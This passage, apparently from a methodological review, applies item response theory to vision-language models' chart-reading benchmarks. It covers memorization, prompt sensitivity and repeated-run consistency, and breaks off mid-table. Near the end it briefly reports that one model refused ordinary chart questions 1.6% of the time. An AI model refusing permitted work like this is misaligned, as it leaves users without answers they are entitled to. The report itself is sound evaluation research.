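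If memory had raised the scores on the original, they should have fallen on the rebuilt version. Only Claude's fell, by less than one point, and Gemini's rose by nine. The new charts may have been easier for Gemini. The prompt could also have hidden any effect of memory, because it told the models to copy the chart's data into a table and check it before answering.

Das and colleagues suspected that GPT-4.5 had memorized nine questions because its answers matched the published wording exactly. This is weak evidence if the prompt included the answer options, as it did in the main experiment, because any correct answer would then match that wording.

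Results for newer models are less reassuring. When Lee and colleagues randomized the VLAT's data, GPT-5.5 fell behind two models that it had beaten on the original test. Harder charts alone would probably have lowered all three scores by similar amounts, so GPT-5.5 seems to have had an advantage on the original. That advantage may have come from knowing the facts in the charts rather than from having seen the test.

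Separating these explanations would take three versions of each item: the original, a new chart with true data that the VLAT never used, and a new chart with invented data. Lower scores on the new true chart than on the original would suggest that the model remembered the test. A further drop with invented data would suggest that the model had relied on facts it already knew. Using only random values can't separate the two explanations, because it makes the chart new and its data false at the same time.

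### Uneven exposure looks like differential item functioning

Suppose an item has a difficulty of 1, so a model with θ = 0 has a 27% chance of solving it by reading the chart. An equally able model that saw the item in training remembers the answer 60% of the time and reads the chart otherwise. Its chance is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.27, or 71%, as if the difficulty were −0.88. The item is 1.9 units easier for the exposed model, which is large differential item functioning (DIF). If half of the models in a calibration had seen the item, its estimated difficulty would be about 0.05, which is too low for the unexposed models and too high for the exposed ones.

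The usual DIF test compares known groups, but developers rarely publish enough about their training data to show which models saw an item. Release dates don't help identify those models for the VLAT, because the test is older than all of them. Release dates are more useful for rebuilt charts, since a model that finished training before a chart existed cannot have memorized it.

Exposure also tends to affect a whole test at once. If a vision-language model has memorized every VLAT item equally well, no item stands out, and the item response model estimates a higher ability. Comparing performance on the VLAT with performance on new items could reveal this, but checking the fit within the VLAT would not.

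### Remedies and their limits

The easiest way to handle related models is to keep one per family. In the example with 37 models, this would leave about nine and raise the standard error of an item's difficulty to about 0.66, compared with 0.52 for all 37 when siblings correlate at 0.50. The reported error becomes more accurate, but useful data is discarded. This method also doesn't remove errors that models share across families. Ali's removal of siblings depended on knowing which models were related.

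Researchers could instead choose models by how they behave. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts by measuring how much a compression program could shorten each pair of models' responses together. Models whose responses had less structure in common tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten text benchmarks, even after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was only −0.22, so this method could help researchers choose a more varied sample but would not guarantee independence.

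Another option is to keep all the models and add family effects. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual text benchmark, gives each model family its own baseline and its own relationship between size and accuracy, and warns that ignoring such groups makes confidence intervals too narrow. For item calibration, a family baseline is not enough, because each model's θ already captures how good it is overall. The item response model needs a term for each combination of family and item:

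P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b + δ))

Here δ is how much easier the item is for this family than for a typical one. The difficulty b then describes a typical family, so eight models from one family no longer outweigh four unrelated models in estimating it. With nine families and 5,000 items, this adds 45,000 values of δ, which can be estimated only with strong assumptions about how much they vary.

Clustered standard errors are simpler. The researcher calibrates the items as usual, then calculates the uncertainty from differences between families instead of between models. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) used cluster-robust intervals for 67 pairs of models from 11 organizations to study how training changes models' descriptions of themselves. Clustering widens the intervals but doesn't change the estimates, so the difficulty in the stacked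 area example would remain 0.85. With only about ten families, clustered standard errors are unreliable and often too small.

Holding out a family can reveal that kind of bias. ATLAS held out one family of language models and checked that family's ability estimates. For charts, researchers should also compare predicted and actual success on each item. In the stacked area example, calibration on the large family alone would predict 10% success for unrelated models, which solve the item 70% of the time. This check cannot reveal a weakness that the held-out family shares with all the others.

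None of these methods prevents memorization. Preventing it requires new charts, which a program can make by generating random values, plotting them and calculating the correct answer from them. Changing only a chart's appearance is not enough. In *The Plot Thickens*, Valentim, Dhanoa and colleagues (2025) expanded the VLAT from 12 to 380 charts by varying the chart type, colours and title, but kept the original data. This suits their study of how design affects models, but a memorized answer could still be correct.

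Later models may also have trained on the rebuilt charts, since Hong and colleagues published them with their results. Seto and colleagues created another version in 2026 and tested whether seeing an earlier version helps. When the prompt included a matching item from an older version with its answer, GPT-5.2 Pro rose from 91.1% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Flash from 93.7% to 95.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 79.9% to 57.3%, possibly because the scoring program misread its long replies. The small gains suggest that knowing an old version doesn't reveal the answers to a new one, although seeing an example in a prompt differs from training on the test.

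New values in a chart can change an item's difficulty, for example by making two bars almost equal, so every new version needs its own calibration. Researchers could put old and new versions on one scale by giving both to the same open models, using copies saved before the new charts existed, which cannot have been trained on them. But these copies fall further behind the newest systems every year, so they would link the easy items well and the hardest ones poorly.

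## How much does the prompt change the measurement?

Item response theory gives each respondent one ability for a whole test, but researchers can give a vision-language model the same test with different prompts. Lee and colleagues ran the VLAT with two. In the first, they asked for only the letter of the answer. In the second, they asked the model to describe the chart, extract the values and explain its reasoning. With the second prompt, GPT-5.5's score rose from 80.1% to 93.9% and Claude-Sonnet-4.6's fell from 89.4% to 83.4%, which reversed their ranking.

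### What counts as the respondent?

"The model" can mean either the trained weights alone or the weights together with an administration, which includes the prompt, the decoding settings and the program that extracts the answer. The weights can only be tested under some administration, so each row of a response matrix describes the combination. A claim about the weights alone requires averaging over several administrations.

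The table converts some of Lee and colleagues' VLAT scores into Rasch abilities, assuming for simplicity that all items have a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Letter only | With explanation | Ability, letter only | Ability, with explanation | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 93.9% | 1.39 | 2.73 | 2.06 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 89.4% | 83.4% | 2.14 | 1.61 | 1.87 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 77.1% | 72.1% | 1.21 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
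| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 58.4% | 86.2% | 0.34 | 1.84 | 1.09 |
| Grok-4.20 | 37.9% | 75.0% | −0.49 | 1.10 | 0.30 |

Claude-Haiku-4.5 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B have almost the same average ability, but each leads the other by about 0.9 units with a different prompt. A company that will always use one prompt needs the ability for that prompt. Someone choosing a model for many users who will word their own questions needs an average over prompts like theirs. A developer who wants to know how well a model can perform at best needs its ability with the best prompt. That figure tends to be too high if the developer picks the prompt and scores the model on the same items, because some prompts do well on those items by luck.

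Decoding settings are also part of the respondent. Lee and colleagues set each model's reasoning control, where it had one, to the lowest level to make the results more reproducible. The scores therefore describe models that do little reasoning before they answer, and higher settings could produce different ability estimates.

The answer extractor can matter even more. When Seto and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read a value from a line chart, it scored 100% with the basic prompt and 0% when the prompt included a solved example, probably because the scoring program misread its long replies. The same fault may explain most of Claude's 23-point drop over the whole test, which amounts to about 1.1 units of ability. Lee and colleagues had a language model extract each answer five times and took the majority result. This produced a letter for all 813,600 replies in their study, but it doesn't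 guarantee that each letter matched the answer given in the reply.

Instructions about guessing change the score without changing how well a model reads charts. Pandey and Ottley found in a pilot test that models never chose "Omit" unless the prompt told them to. With such a prompt, Gemini omitted 22.5% of the questions and the other models 7% to 8%. Seto and colleagues instead told models to guess when unsure. A model that can work out the answers to 60% of a set of four-option items would score 60% if it omitted the rest and 70% if it guessed. Its estimated ability under the Rasch model would be 0.41 in the first case and 0.85 in the second, although the instruction changed only the guessing floor, c.

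Many papers leave out the information needed to identify the respondent. Seto and colleagues reviewed 23 conference papers from 2025 that used language models on visualizations and found that 12 did not include their prompts.

### Chart scores before and after a new prompt

The Charts-of-Thought prompt that Das and colleagues used on the VLAT makes models put the chart's data in a table, sort it and check it, then answer using only the table. The generic prompt simply asks for the best answer based on the chart. On the rebuilt VLAT, all three models did better with the longer prompt:

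| Model | Correct out of 53, generic | Correct, Charts-of-Thought | With guessing penalty, generic | With penalty, Charts-of-Thought | Gain in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 34.67 | 42.00 | 23.50 | 35.67 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 42.67 | 46.67 | 37.72 | 42.78 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.33 | 50.33 | 39.89 | 49.44 | 1.30 |

The last column again assumes items of equal difficulty. GPT-4.5 gained the most correct answers, but Claude gained the most ability, because going from 44 to 50 out of 53 removed most of its remaining errors. Das and colleagues write that an answer counted only if it was correct in all three trials, but scores such as 34.67 suggest that they averaged the trials instead. They did not run the generic prompt on the original VLAT, so the two prompts can't be compared for these models on that version.

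The effect was less uniform in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The explanation prompt raised the 15 models' average VLAT score by 13 points, but individual changes ranged from −6 to +37. Eight models beat the human average of 65.5% with the letter-only prompt, and 14 did with the explanation prompt. Changing the prompt also reordered the models more than randomizing all the data in the charts did. The rank correlation between scores was 0.75 across the two prompts, and 0.94 between the original and randomized charts with the letter-only prompt.

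Models that gained from the explanation prompt on the VLAT also tended to gain on the version with randomized data, and the two sets of gains correlate at 0.90. The effect of a given prompt on a given model is therefore fairly stable rather than random noise, at least on charts of the same types.

The prompt made little difference for some strong models. Claude-Opus-4.7 scored 94.9% with one prompt and 94.7% with the other, and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 99.7% and 98.8%. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash improved slightly when Seto and colleagues added a solved example, but did not improve further when the example also explained the solution. GPT-5.2 Pro stayed at 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95.2% to 91.9%, below its score with the basic prompt. These results are null or mixed, but models that already answer nearly everything correctly have little room to improve.

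More reasoning can also make answers worse. Wang and colleagues, who had tested extraction and calculation separately, found that using a reasoning prompt for every ChartQA question lowered accuracy because it changed many correct direct answers to wrong ones. They then trained an add-on that chooses between the direct and reasoned answers when they differ, which raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 86.7% to 91.4%. The higher score belongs to Qwen3.5 and the add-on together, so it should not replace Qwen3.5's own score in a response matrix.

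A prompt can also affect answers by changing the length of the reply, even when the model doesn't follow the instructions. On charts that contradict known facts, Lee and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-32B to give priority to the facts, but it followed the charts more often than before. Its median reply grew from 7 to 212 tokens (pieces of text), and the replies typically began by describing the chart. The researchers suspect that writing these longer replies made the model use the chart more, though they did not test this directly.

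### Rewording and rearranging the question

There is less evidence about small changes to chart questions, such as reordering the answer options. Hong and colleagues found in a pilot study that the order could affect the answers, so they balanced it over 120 trials per question, as later studies did. This removes much of the effect from the average score but doesn't show how large it was. Pandey and Ottley write that their ten randomized trials controlled for sensitivity to prompts as well as order, but ten trials with the same instructions cannot show how the wording affects the answers.

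In studies of general images, the size of the prompt's effect varies. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) moved the question from after the image to before it without changing the wording. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 8.1 points on one benchmark and 9.5 on another. Four of the five models tested did clearly worse with the question first, while Gemma was barely affected.

*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined six image tasks on which a larger model did worse than a smaller one. Reordering the answer options changed the size of these gaps but did not reverse them. On a jigsaw task, the larger model improved by 9 points when the options appeared in reverse order. The six tasks were among the ten with the strongest gaps, so reordering might more easily reverse closer comparisons.

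*PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of image questions, though it does not focus on charts either. It tested 22 models from seven families on seven datasets, with 11 changes to the text or image. Some changes kept the right answer, such as making the question wordier or blurring the image, while others reversed a word's meaning or otherwise changed the answer, such as replacing "longer" with "shorter". On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect, rescaled accuracy averaged 0.49 on the original questions, 0.46 when they became instructions, 0.42 when they became wordier and 0.24 when a word became its opposite.

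Here, a change to the prompt counts as a prompt effect only if the right answer stays the same. Reversing a question's meaning creates a new item, which a model may fail because it misunderstands opposites.

Just making the questions wordier changed many individual answers. Agreement between answers to the original and wordier versions was 0.63 on the rescaled measure. If all the questions had two options, as in six of the seven datasets, 18.5% of the answers would have changed, while accuracy would have fallen only from 74.5% to 71%. About 11% of answers would have gone from right to wrong and 7.5% from wrong to right. Accuracy can therefore stay nearly the same even when there are many changes in which items a model gets right.

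Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that models in the same family have similar sensitivities. Agreement scores averaged over all the changes support this for Cambrian, whose four models scored between 0.54 and 0.64, and for the two LLaVA-1.5 models, which scored 0.48 and 0.51. But InternVL2 ranged from 0.31 for its smallest model to 0.71 for its largest, so sensitivity also depends on size. If models in a family respond alike, a prompt that suits the family raises all their scores together, which adds to the dependence between related models.

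Rewording a question also changes models' answers about medical images, though this is not evidence about charts. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) paired 26,850 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays with paraphrases. Between 3% and 37% of answers changed, depending on the model and dataset. Replacing a term with a synonym changed 6% to 8% of answers, while rewording "Is there X?" as, for example, "Is there any sign of X?" changed 25% to 35%.

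A model can also give stable answers because it ignores the image. On a subset of the X-ray questions, MedGemma-27B changed its answer 9.4% of the time when the question was reworded, and the smaller MedGemma-4B changed its answer 18.2% of the time. But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image, the larger model still gave the same answer 85.0% of the time and the smaller one 66.4%. A model that answered VLAT questions from memory could be just as stable.

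Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* that shuffling the options changed most models' answers about breast X-rays. They also added options such as "Not Assessable", so the order alone may not explain the changes. On one of their two tasks, none of the four models did better than always choosing the most common category. Models that perform this poorly may be unusually sensitive to how a question is presented.

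### A higher ability or a different test?

A prompt can raise a model's chances on every item by the same amount, or it can change which items are hard. To separate these effects, it helps to write the 2PL in terms of the logit, log(P/(1 − P)), which turns a probability back into a position on the ability scale. With a term for the prompt, the model becomes

logit P = a(θ + δ − b)

Here θ is the model's average ability over a defined set of prompts, and δ is how much better or worse it does with this prompt. (In the formula for related models, δ was a family's advantage on an item.) With only one prompt, researchers can estimate θ + δ but not θ and δ separately.

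This version assumes that the prompt shifts a model's position equally on all items, so the difficulties keep their meaning. A further term, λ, allows an item to become easier or harder with a particular prompt:

logit P = a(θ + δ − b + λ)

The table shows both effects for a model with θ = 0 and items with a = 1.

| Difficulty with prompt A | Success with prompt A | Prompt B: δ = 1 | Prompt C: λ = −2, 0 and 2 |
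|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 88% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Expected number correct | 1.50 | 2.11 | 1.50 |

Compared with prompt A, prompt B raises the score but keeps the order of difficulty, while prompt C leaves the score unchanged but reverses the order. If researchers calibrated these items with prompt A and then ran an adaptive test with prompt C, they would treat the model's hardest item as its easiest. This is a form of differential item functioning in which the groups are prompts.

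GPT-5.2 Pro's total score hardly changed between Seto and colleagues' prompts, but its success on some items changed a great deal:

| Item | Basic prompt | Solved example | Example with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map, comparing regions | 1% | 38% | 75% |
| Bubble chart, finding clusters | 34% | 90% | 100% |
| Stacked area chart, finding a trend | 85% | 96% | 29% |
| Scatterplot, finding anomalies | 100% | 85% | 73% |
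| All 53 items | 91.1% | 93.6% | 93.6% |

Each single-item figure comes from 120 trials with the basic prompt and 48 with each other prompt, so chance cannot explain the largest changes. Between the first and last prompts, GPT-5.2 Pro gained 5.7 logits on the map item and lost 2.6 on the trend item.

Part of this effect is specific to GPT-5.2 Pro and does not belong in λ, which describes a change that all models share. Gemini 3 Flash always answered the map item correctly, regardless of prompt, and its success on the trend item fell only from 70% to 63% between the first and last prompts. Estimating the model-specific part would need a separate term for each combination of model, item and prompt, and several runs of each combination.

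Charts-of-Thought seems to improve performance generally while also affecting particular items differently. Claude's success rate on the items hardest for people rose from 64.7% to 88.2%, a gain of 1.4 units, close to its overall gain of 1.3. But GPT-4.5 and Gemini did worse on the treemap, although their total scores rose. This may be because the prompt requires the values on both axes, and a treemap has no axes. But there are so few treemap items that a single changed answer could also produce the drop.

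Item difficulties estimated with one prompt should be used only with that prompt unless researchers have checked them with others. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) found that its IRT-based methods could still predict language models' overall performance when the instructions differed from those in the calibration data. But errors for individual items can cancel out in a total, so this is weaker evidence that each item keeps its difficulty.

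### How many prompts does a test need?

Generalizability theory is the established method for answering this question. It divides the variation in scores among the things being measured and the conditions of measurement, which it calls facets, such as prompts or runs. It then predicts how measurement reliability would change with more prompts or runs. For ranking models that all receive the same n prompts, the formula is

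reliability = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × prompt)/n + V(remaining error))

V stands for variance, and V(model × prompt) is the variance of δ. Suppose ability has a variance of 1.0, δ a variance of 0.25, and the remaining error a variance of 0.10. With one prompt, the reliability is 1.0/1.35, or 0.74. With five prompts, the 0.25 shrinks to 0.05 and the reliability rises to 1.0/1.15, or 0.87. The 0.10 stays the same in this example because it comes from the choice of items, and every prompt uses the same items. Adding items could raise the reliability with one prompt to at most 0.80, by removing the 0.10 entirely.

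Lee and colleagues' VLAT scores allow a rough estimate of reliability for real models. In squared percentage points, the variance between the 15 models is about 146 and the model-by-prompt variance is about 84, which gives a reliability of 0.64 for one prompt and 0.90 for five. These figures treat the 53 items as fixed. Random variation between runs adds almost no variance because each score averages 6,360 replies. With only 15 models and two prompts, the 95% interval for the one-prompt reliability runs from about 0.2 to 0.85. Lee and colleagues also chose two very different prompts, so ordinary rewording would probably reduce reliability less.

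A prompt effect that is equal for all models doesn't change their ranking, so the formula leaves it out. The effect does matter when researchers compare models with a fixed standard, such as the human average. Counting the 13-point average gain from the explanation prompt as error lowers the estimate for one prompt from 0.64 to about 0.47.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applied generalizability theory to language models' ratings of how appropriately second-language learners use language. Repeated runs with the same model and prompt agreed closely, at 0.91 to 0.94, which made the ratings look much more dependable than they were. The reliability of a single combination was only 0.74 once differences between prompts and models counted as error. Spreading the ratings over more prompts and models improved reliability most, and extra runs improved it least.

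*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found instead that the prompt contributed little variation compared with other sources. It tested a basic prompt, one that asked for reasoning and one that supplied background material. Because the two results differ, prompt effects need to be measured for each task. Neither study gives a number that applies to chart tests, because both treated differences between models as measurement error, while researchers use chart tests to measure those differences.

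### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model adds conditions of measurement to the Rasch formula. It is common where several people grade the same work and some are stricter than others. A version for chart questions could treat each prompt as if it were a grader with its own severity, s:

logit P = θ − b − s

This puts models, items and prompts on one scale. Researchers can then compare models that received different prompts, provided that the prompts have enough models and items in common. They must also assume that a prompt has the same effect on every model and item. Lee and colleagues' data clearly violate this assumption, because the explanation prompt raised the scores of 11 models and lowered those of the other four.

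*Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to ratings of hate speech, explains that the Rasch tradition treats such a misfit as information about the items, the raters or the trait, not as a reason to keep adjusting the model. For charts, a researcher could fit the simple version first, then look for vision-language models and items whose results with a certain prompt are far from its predictions. GPT-5.2 Pro's results on the map comparison would stand out.

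Two papers already use the model for similar purposes. *DRIVE-T* (2025) uses it to select questions for tests of how well people read data visualizations, with people, raters and tasks as the three facets. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to ratings of text summaries, separately for human raters and language models, so a severity of 1 for a human rater doesn't necessarily mean the same as a severity of 1 for a language model.

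*Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) fits a many-facet model with lme4, a standard statistics package, to compare human, machine and language-model scoring. The same software could estimate the variances of δ and λ for chart questions if all items have the same discrimination. A researcher would fit the model with and without each term and test whether including the term significantly improves the fit.

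Such an analysis can run each prompt on only some of the items. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) puts prompts instead of models in the rows of the response matrix, and uses an IRT-type model to estimate how one language model's performance varies across them. It gives each prompt about the same number of items and each item about the same number of prompts. For the VLAT, 100 prompts with ten items each would need 1,000 replies per model instead of 5,300, and each item would appear with about 19 prompts. The estimate for any single prompt would be rough, with a standard error of at least 0.63 under the Rasch model, but the average over all 100 would be much more precise.

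## Does a high ability score mean reliable chart reading?

"Reliable" can describe either a test score or a model. A score has high measurement reliability if repeating the test would give nearly the same score. IRT reports a score's precision as a standard error, but it does not by itself measure response consistency, which is high when a model answers the same chart question correctly every time, even after harmless changes to the wording or the image.

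Suppose Model A always answers the same 90 of 100 chart questions correctly and always fails the other ten, while Model B has a 90% chance of success on every question. After one run, both score about 90. If every item has a difficulty of 0, the Rasch model gives both an ability of about 2.2 with a standard error of 0.33. A second run would distinguish them, because Model A would fail the same ten questions again, while Model B would repeat only about one of its roughly ten failures. Model A would answer 90% of the questions correctly in all five of five runs, compared with about 59% (0.9⁵) for Model B.

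A longer test would not reveal the difference. With 5,000 questions, Model B's score would typically vary by only 0.4 percentage points between runs, so measurement reliability would be almost perfect, but the model would still get only 59% of the questions right five times in a row.

In an item response model, a 90% chance of success can mean that every model of that ability succeeds on nine tries out of ten, or that nine out of ten such models always succeed while the tenth always fails. A response matrix with one run per model is not enough to tell these cases apart. Taking the majority answer from five runs would raise Model B's accuracy to 99%, because its errors vary from run to run, but would leave Model A's at 90%, because it fails on the same charts every time. However, Model A's failures can be found by testing and then avoided.

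### What repeated runs show

Real models fall between these extremes. GPT-5.2 Pro averaged 91.1% on Seto and colleagues' VLAT-style items but was right in all 120 trials on only 77% of them. If it had been like Model B, it would almost certainly have missed every item at least once.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of consistency, ran 18 current models six times on each of 544 questions that most people can answer easily. The questions form 136 families of four similar tasks, such as naming the colours of certain letters in four different signs, but only seven families involve charts.

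The researchers used the six runs to calculate the chance that four runs picked at random would all be right. A model that is right in five of the six runs gets 1/3, because only five of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the failed run. The strictest measure requires four right answers to each of the four questions in a family, or 16 in total. The table includes two older models that the researchers tested for reference.

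| Model | Single try | Right in all four runs | Right at least once in four | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 94.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.6% | 72.6% | 88.8% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.3% | 76.8% | 85.8% | 47.3% |

GPT-6.2 Astra resembles Model A, since it was either right in every run or wrong in every run on almost every question. It completed 92.4% of the families without an error. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would have completed only 70%. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 were almost tied on single tries, but Claude was right in all four runs more often. The margins of error are wide enough that this gap could be due to chance.

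The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall from 100% came from inconsistency, meaning questions that a model got right in some of its six runs and wrong in others. The rest came from questions that a model failed in all six runs. The scores understate how reliable the models are on everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed.

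Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. More reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned more, its score on the strictest measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbol tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. On the seven chart families, extra reasoning raised the 18 models' average by 5 points. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, but nobody tested their consistency.

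### The same question with new data

A model that reads charts reliably should also answer correctly when the numbers in a chart change. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Chartographer*, turned 440 questions from three chart benchmarks into families. They rewrote each chart as plotting code, generated ten versions with new data, and calculated the new answers from that data. These are the averages for nine commercial models:

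| Source of the charts | Original chart | New data | New data, if the original was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 91.6% | 88.6% | 93% |
| CharXiv | 59.2% | 61.6% | 73% |
| ChartMuseum | 56.7% | 44.7% | 58% |

On CharXiv, models failed more than a quarter of the new versions of charts they had originally solved. Their average score barely changed because they also solved new versions of charts they had originally failed.

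Some of these failures result from how the researchers selected the families. If a model solved the original by luck, it will often fail the new versions, even if they are no harder. The selection cannot explain the 12-point drop on ChartMuseum, a benchmark of varied real-world charts, because that comparison includes every family. Redrawing the charts did not cause the drop either, since the models scored 57.1% on redrawn charts with the original data.

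Jiang, Hwang and colleagues also repeated the ChartMuseum test twice with five GPT models. In 321 cases, a model solved the original chart but failed on at least one other in its family, and 67% of these cases recurred in both reruns. This is only weak evidence that the models have stable weaknesses, because a model could fail on a different chart each time. If a model had a random 15% chance of failing on each of the ten new charts in a family, about 64% of cases would recur in both reruns.

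Damaging the image is a different kind of test, because a badly damaged chart may be unreadable for people too. *CHAOS* (Moured, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 42 people to set three levels of damage for ChartQA images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 87.8% on clean charts and 85.5% at the easy level, where at least 90% of people could still answer. It scored 49.9% at the hard level, but for some kinds of damage only one or two people could answer at that level. Only the small drop at the easy level is therefore good evidence of inconsistency.

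### Right answers from wrong readings

A model can also reach a correct final answer after misreading the chart, as in Wang and colleagues' tests of extraction and calculation. *ChartR* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides questions about 200 charts into 4 to 10 smaller steps, such as reading a value or comparing two bars. Later steps can depend on the model's earlier answers. Each chart also has blurred, noisy and watermarked versions, and one with the printed values removed.

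In *ChartR*, the best of the 12 models in the main comparison, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered 83.0% of the individual steps and 78.2% of the final questions correctly, averaged over the original and altered charts. It got every step and the final answer right only 50.6% of the time, and most of the other models did so less than 10% of the time. About a third of Gemini's correct final answers therefore followed at least one wrong step, but an ordinary response matrix would record them as successes.

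Gemini's errors clustered on certain charts. If it had an independent 83% chance of success on each of eight steps, it would complete only 23% of the chains without an error. Errors that carry over from one step to the next probably explain some of this clustering.

Newer models did better, but some still did much worse without the printed values. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 75% of the chains on the original charts and 20% without printed values, while GPT-5-mini fell only from 81% to 70%. Removing the values makes the task harder, because the model has to estimate them from the axes. Still, the results show that a model can score well on labelled charts without being able to read unlabelled ones reliably.

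The robustness measure in *ChartR* compares average accuracy on the original and altered charts. A model that failed a different tenth of the questions on each version would therefore appear perfectly robust. Measuring response consistency requires calculating the share of questions that a model gets right on every version.

*PlotChain* (Ravishankara, 2026) scored intermediate readings on 450 generated engineering plots, 30 of each of 15 types. Most plots require several numbers, and each counts as correct if it falls within a tolerance based on how precisely a person could read the plot. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 83.1% of the final values right, but it got every final value right on only 72.0% of the plots. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 77.7% and 61.3%.

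Plots of band-pass filters, which let through only a range of frequencies, were the hardest. None of the four models got all the final values right on any of the 30 plots. To find the width of the range, a model has to read two frequencies and subtract one from the other, so small errors in both readings can add up to a large error in the answer. Ravishankara ran each model only once per plot, so these results don't show whether the same failures would happen again.

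### Adding repeated tries to the model

Kelly and colleagues used a 2PL only to help choose which questions to publish, and calculated consistency directly from the repeated runs. IRT can also include repeated runs. In Takayama and Shimizu's method, a cell can contain the number of correct answers in several tries, which the 2PL treats as a binomial count.

A binomial count assumes that the 2PL gives the right success rate for every model and item. This assumption fits Model B but not Model A, whose counts over five tries are always five or zero. A beta-binomial model can fit both models because it adds a correlation, ρ, between a model's tries at the same item after accounting for ability and difficulty. If each model has its own ρ, two models with the same θ can differ in consistency. The table shows what five tries would look like for items with an average success rate of 90%.

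| ρ | Right five times | Mixed results | Wrong five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Model B) | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 30% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| 1 (Model A) | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Like linked items, repeated runs can make an ability estimate look too precise. Treating Model A's five runs as independent answers would reduce the reported standard error by more than half. Takayama and Shimizu treat all the answers to an item as one cluster when they calculate standard errors for abilities, which avoids this problem as long as different items are independent.

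A few correct answers to a single item are weak evidence that a model answers it reliably. A model that is right five times out of five could still have a true success rate on that item as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. After 120 correct answers out of 120, the lower limit is 97.5%. Measuring consistency over a whole test takes far fewer runs per item, because the estimate of ρ uses data from all the items.

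### Families of charts with a shared difficulty

For generated charts, researchers can estimate a difficulty for the family and a spread around it:

logit P = θ − b − e

Here b is the family's average difficulty, and e is how much harder or easier this chart is than that average. Within a family, e averages zero, and its standard deviation is the spread.

Suppose a family has a difficulty of −1 and a spread of 2. A model with θ = 2 has a 95% chance of success on a typical chart from the family. On a chart one standard deviation harder, its chance is 73%, and about one chart in six is at least that hard. If the spread were close to zero, the model would have about a 95% chance on every chart. A new chart from a calibrated family could be used without being calibrated separately, but its difficulty would be less certain if the family had a larger spread.

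Results from Kelly and colleagues suggest that similar questions can differ a lot in difficulty. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and that version accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. Because many models share this failure, it belongs in e. A failure that only one model repeats would need its own term, like γ in the testlet model.

Four questions are too few to estimate the spread of a single family well. Even if each chart's difficulty were known exactly, the estimate would typically be off by about 40%, compared with 24% for ten charts and 13% for 30. Researchers with small families could assume that similar families have similar spreads. No study is known to have fitted a model with this assumption to vision-language models' answers about charts.

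### Slips by able models

In the 2PL, a very able model has almost a 100% chance of success on an easy item. The four-parameter model adds an upper limit, d, to the guessing floor, c:

P(correct) = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

With an upper limit of d = 0.95 and no guessing, even the best model fails 5% of the time. This limit makes ability estimates less sensitive to a single slip. Suppose a model answers eight of nine items with a difficulty of 0 correctly, then fails a very easy item with a difficulty of −4. That failure lowers its ability estimate from 2.08 to 1.26 under the Rasch model, but only from 2.68 to 2.60 if every item has d = 0.95.

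This tolerance is a drawback for judging reliability, because users need to know about failures on easy questions. The four-parameter model normally gives each item its own upper limit, which describes the item rather than the vision-language model being tested. This limit is also hard to estimate, because only the answers of very able models provide information about it, and a wrong answer key would lower it too. Giving each vision-language model its own upper limit would be more useful here, since the difference between that limit and 1 would be the model's slip rate.

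A single slip rate would still miss some patterns. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time in Kelly and colleagues' tests, but these refusals were concentrated in 4.4% of the families, which makes them closer to Model A's stable failures than to random slips.

### Unexpected failures on easy items

Person-fit statistics measure how well a respondent's pattern of answers agrees with the fitted item response model. A common one, lz, takes the logarithm of the pattern's probability, subtracts the value expected at the respondent's ability, and divides by the standard deviation. Values below about −1.96 suggest that something other than ability and difficulty affected the answers.

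In the example below, three models have a known ability of 1 and answer ten items, two at each difficulty from −2 to 2. All three get seven right.

| Items failed | lz |
|---|---|
| Both at 2, one at 1 | 1.2 |
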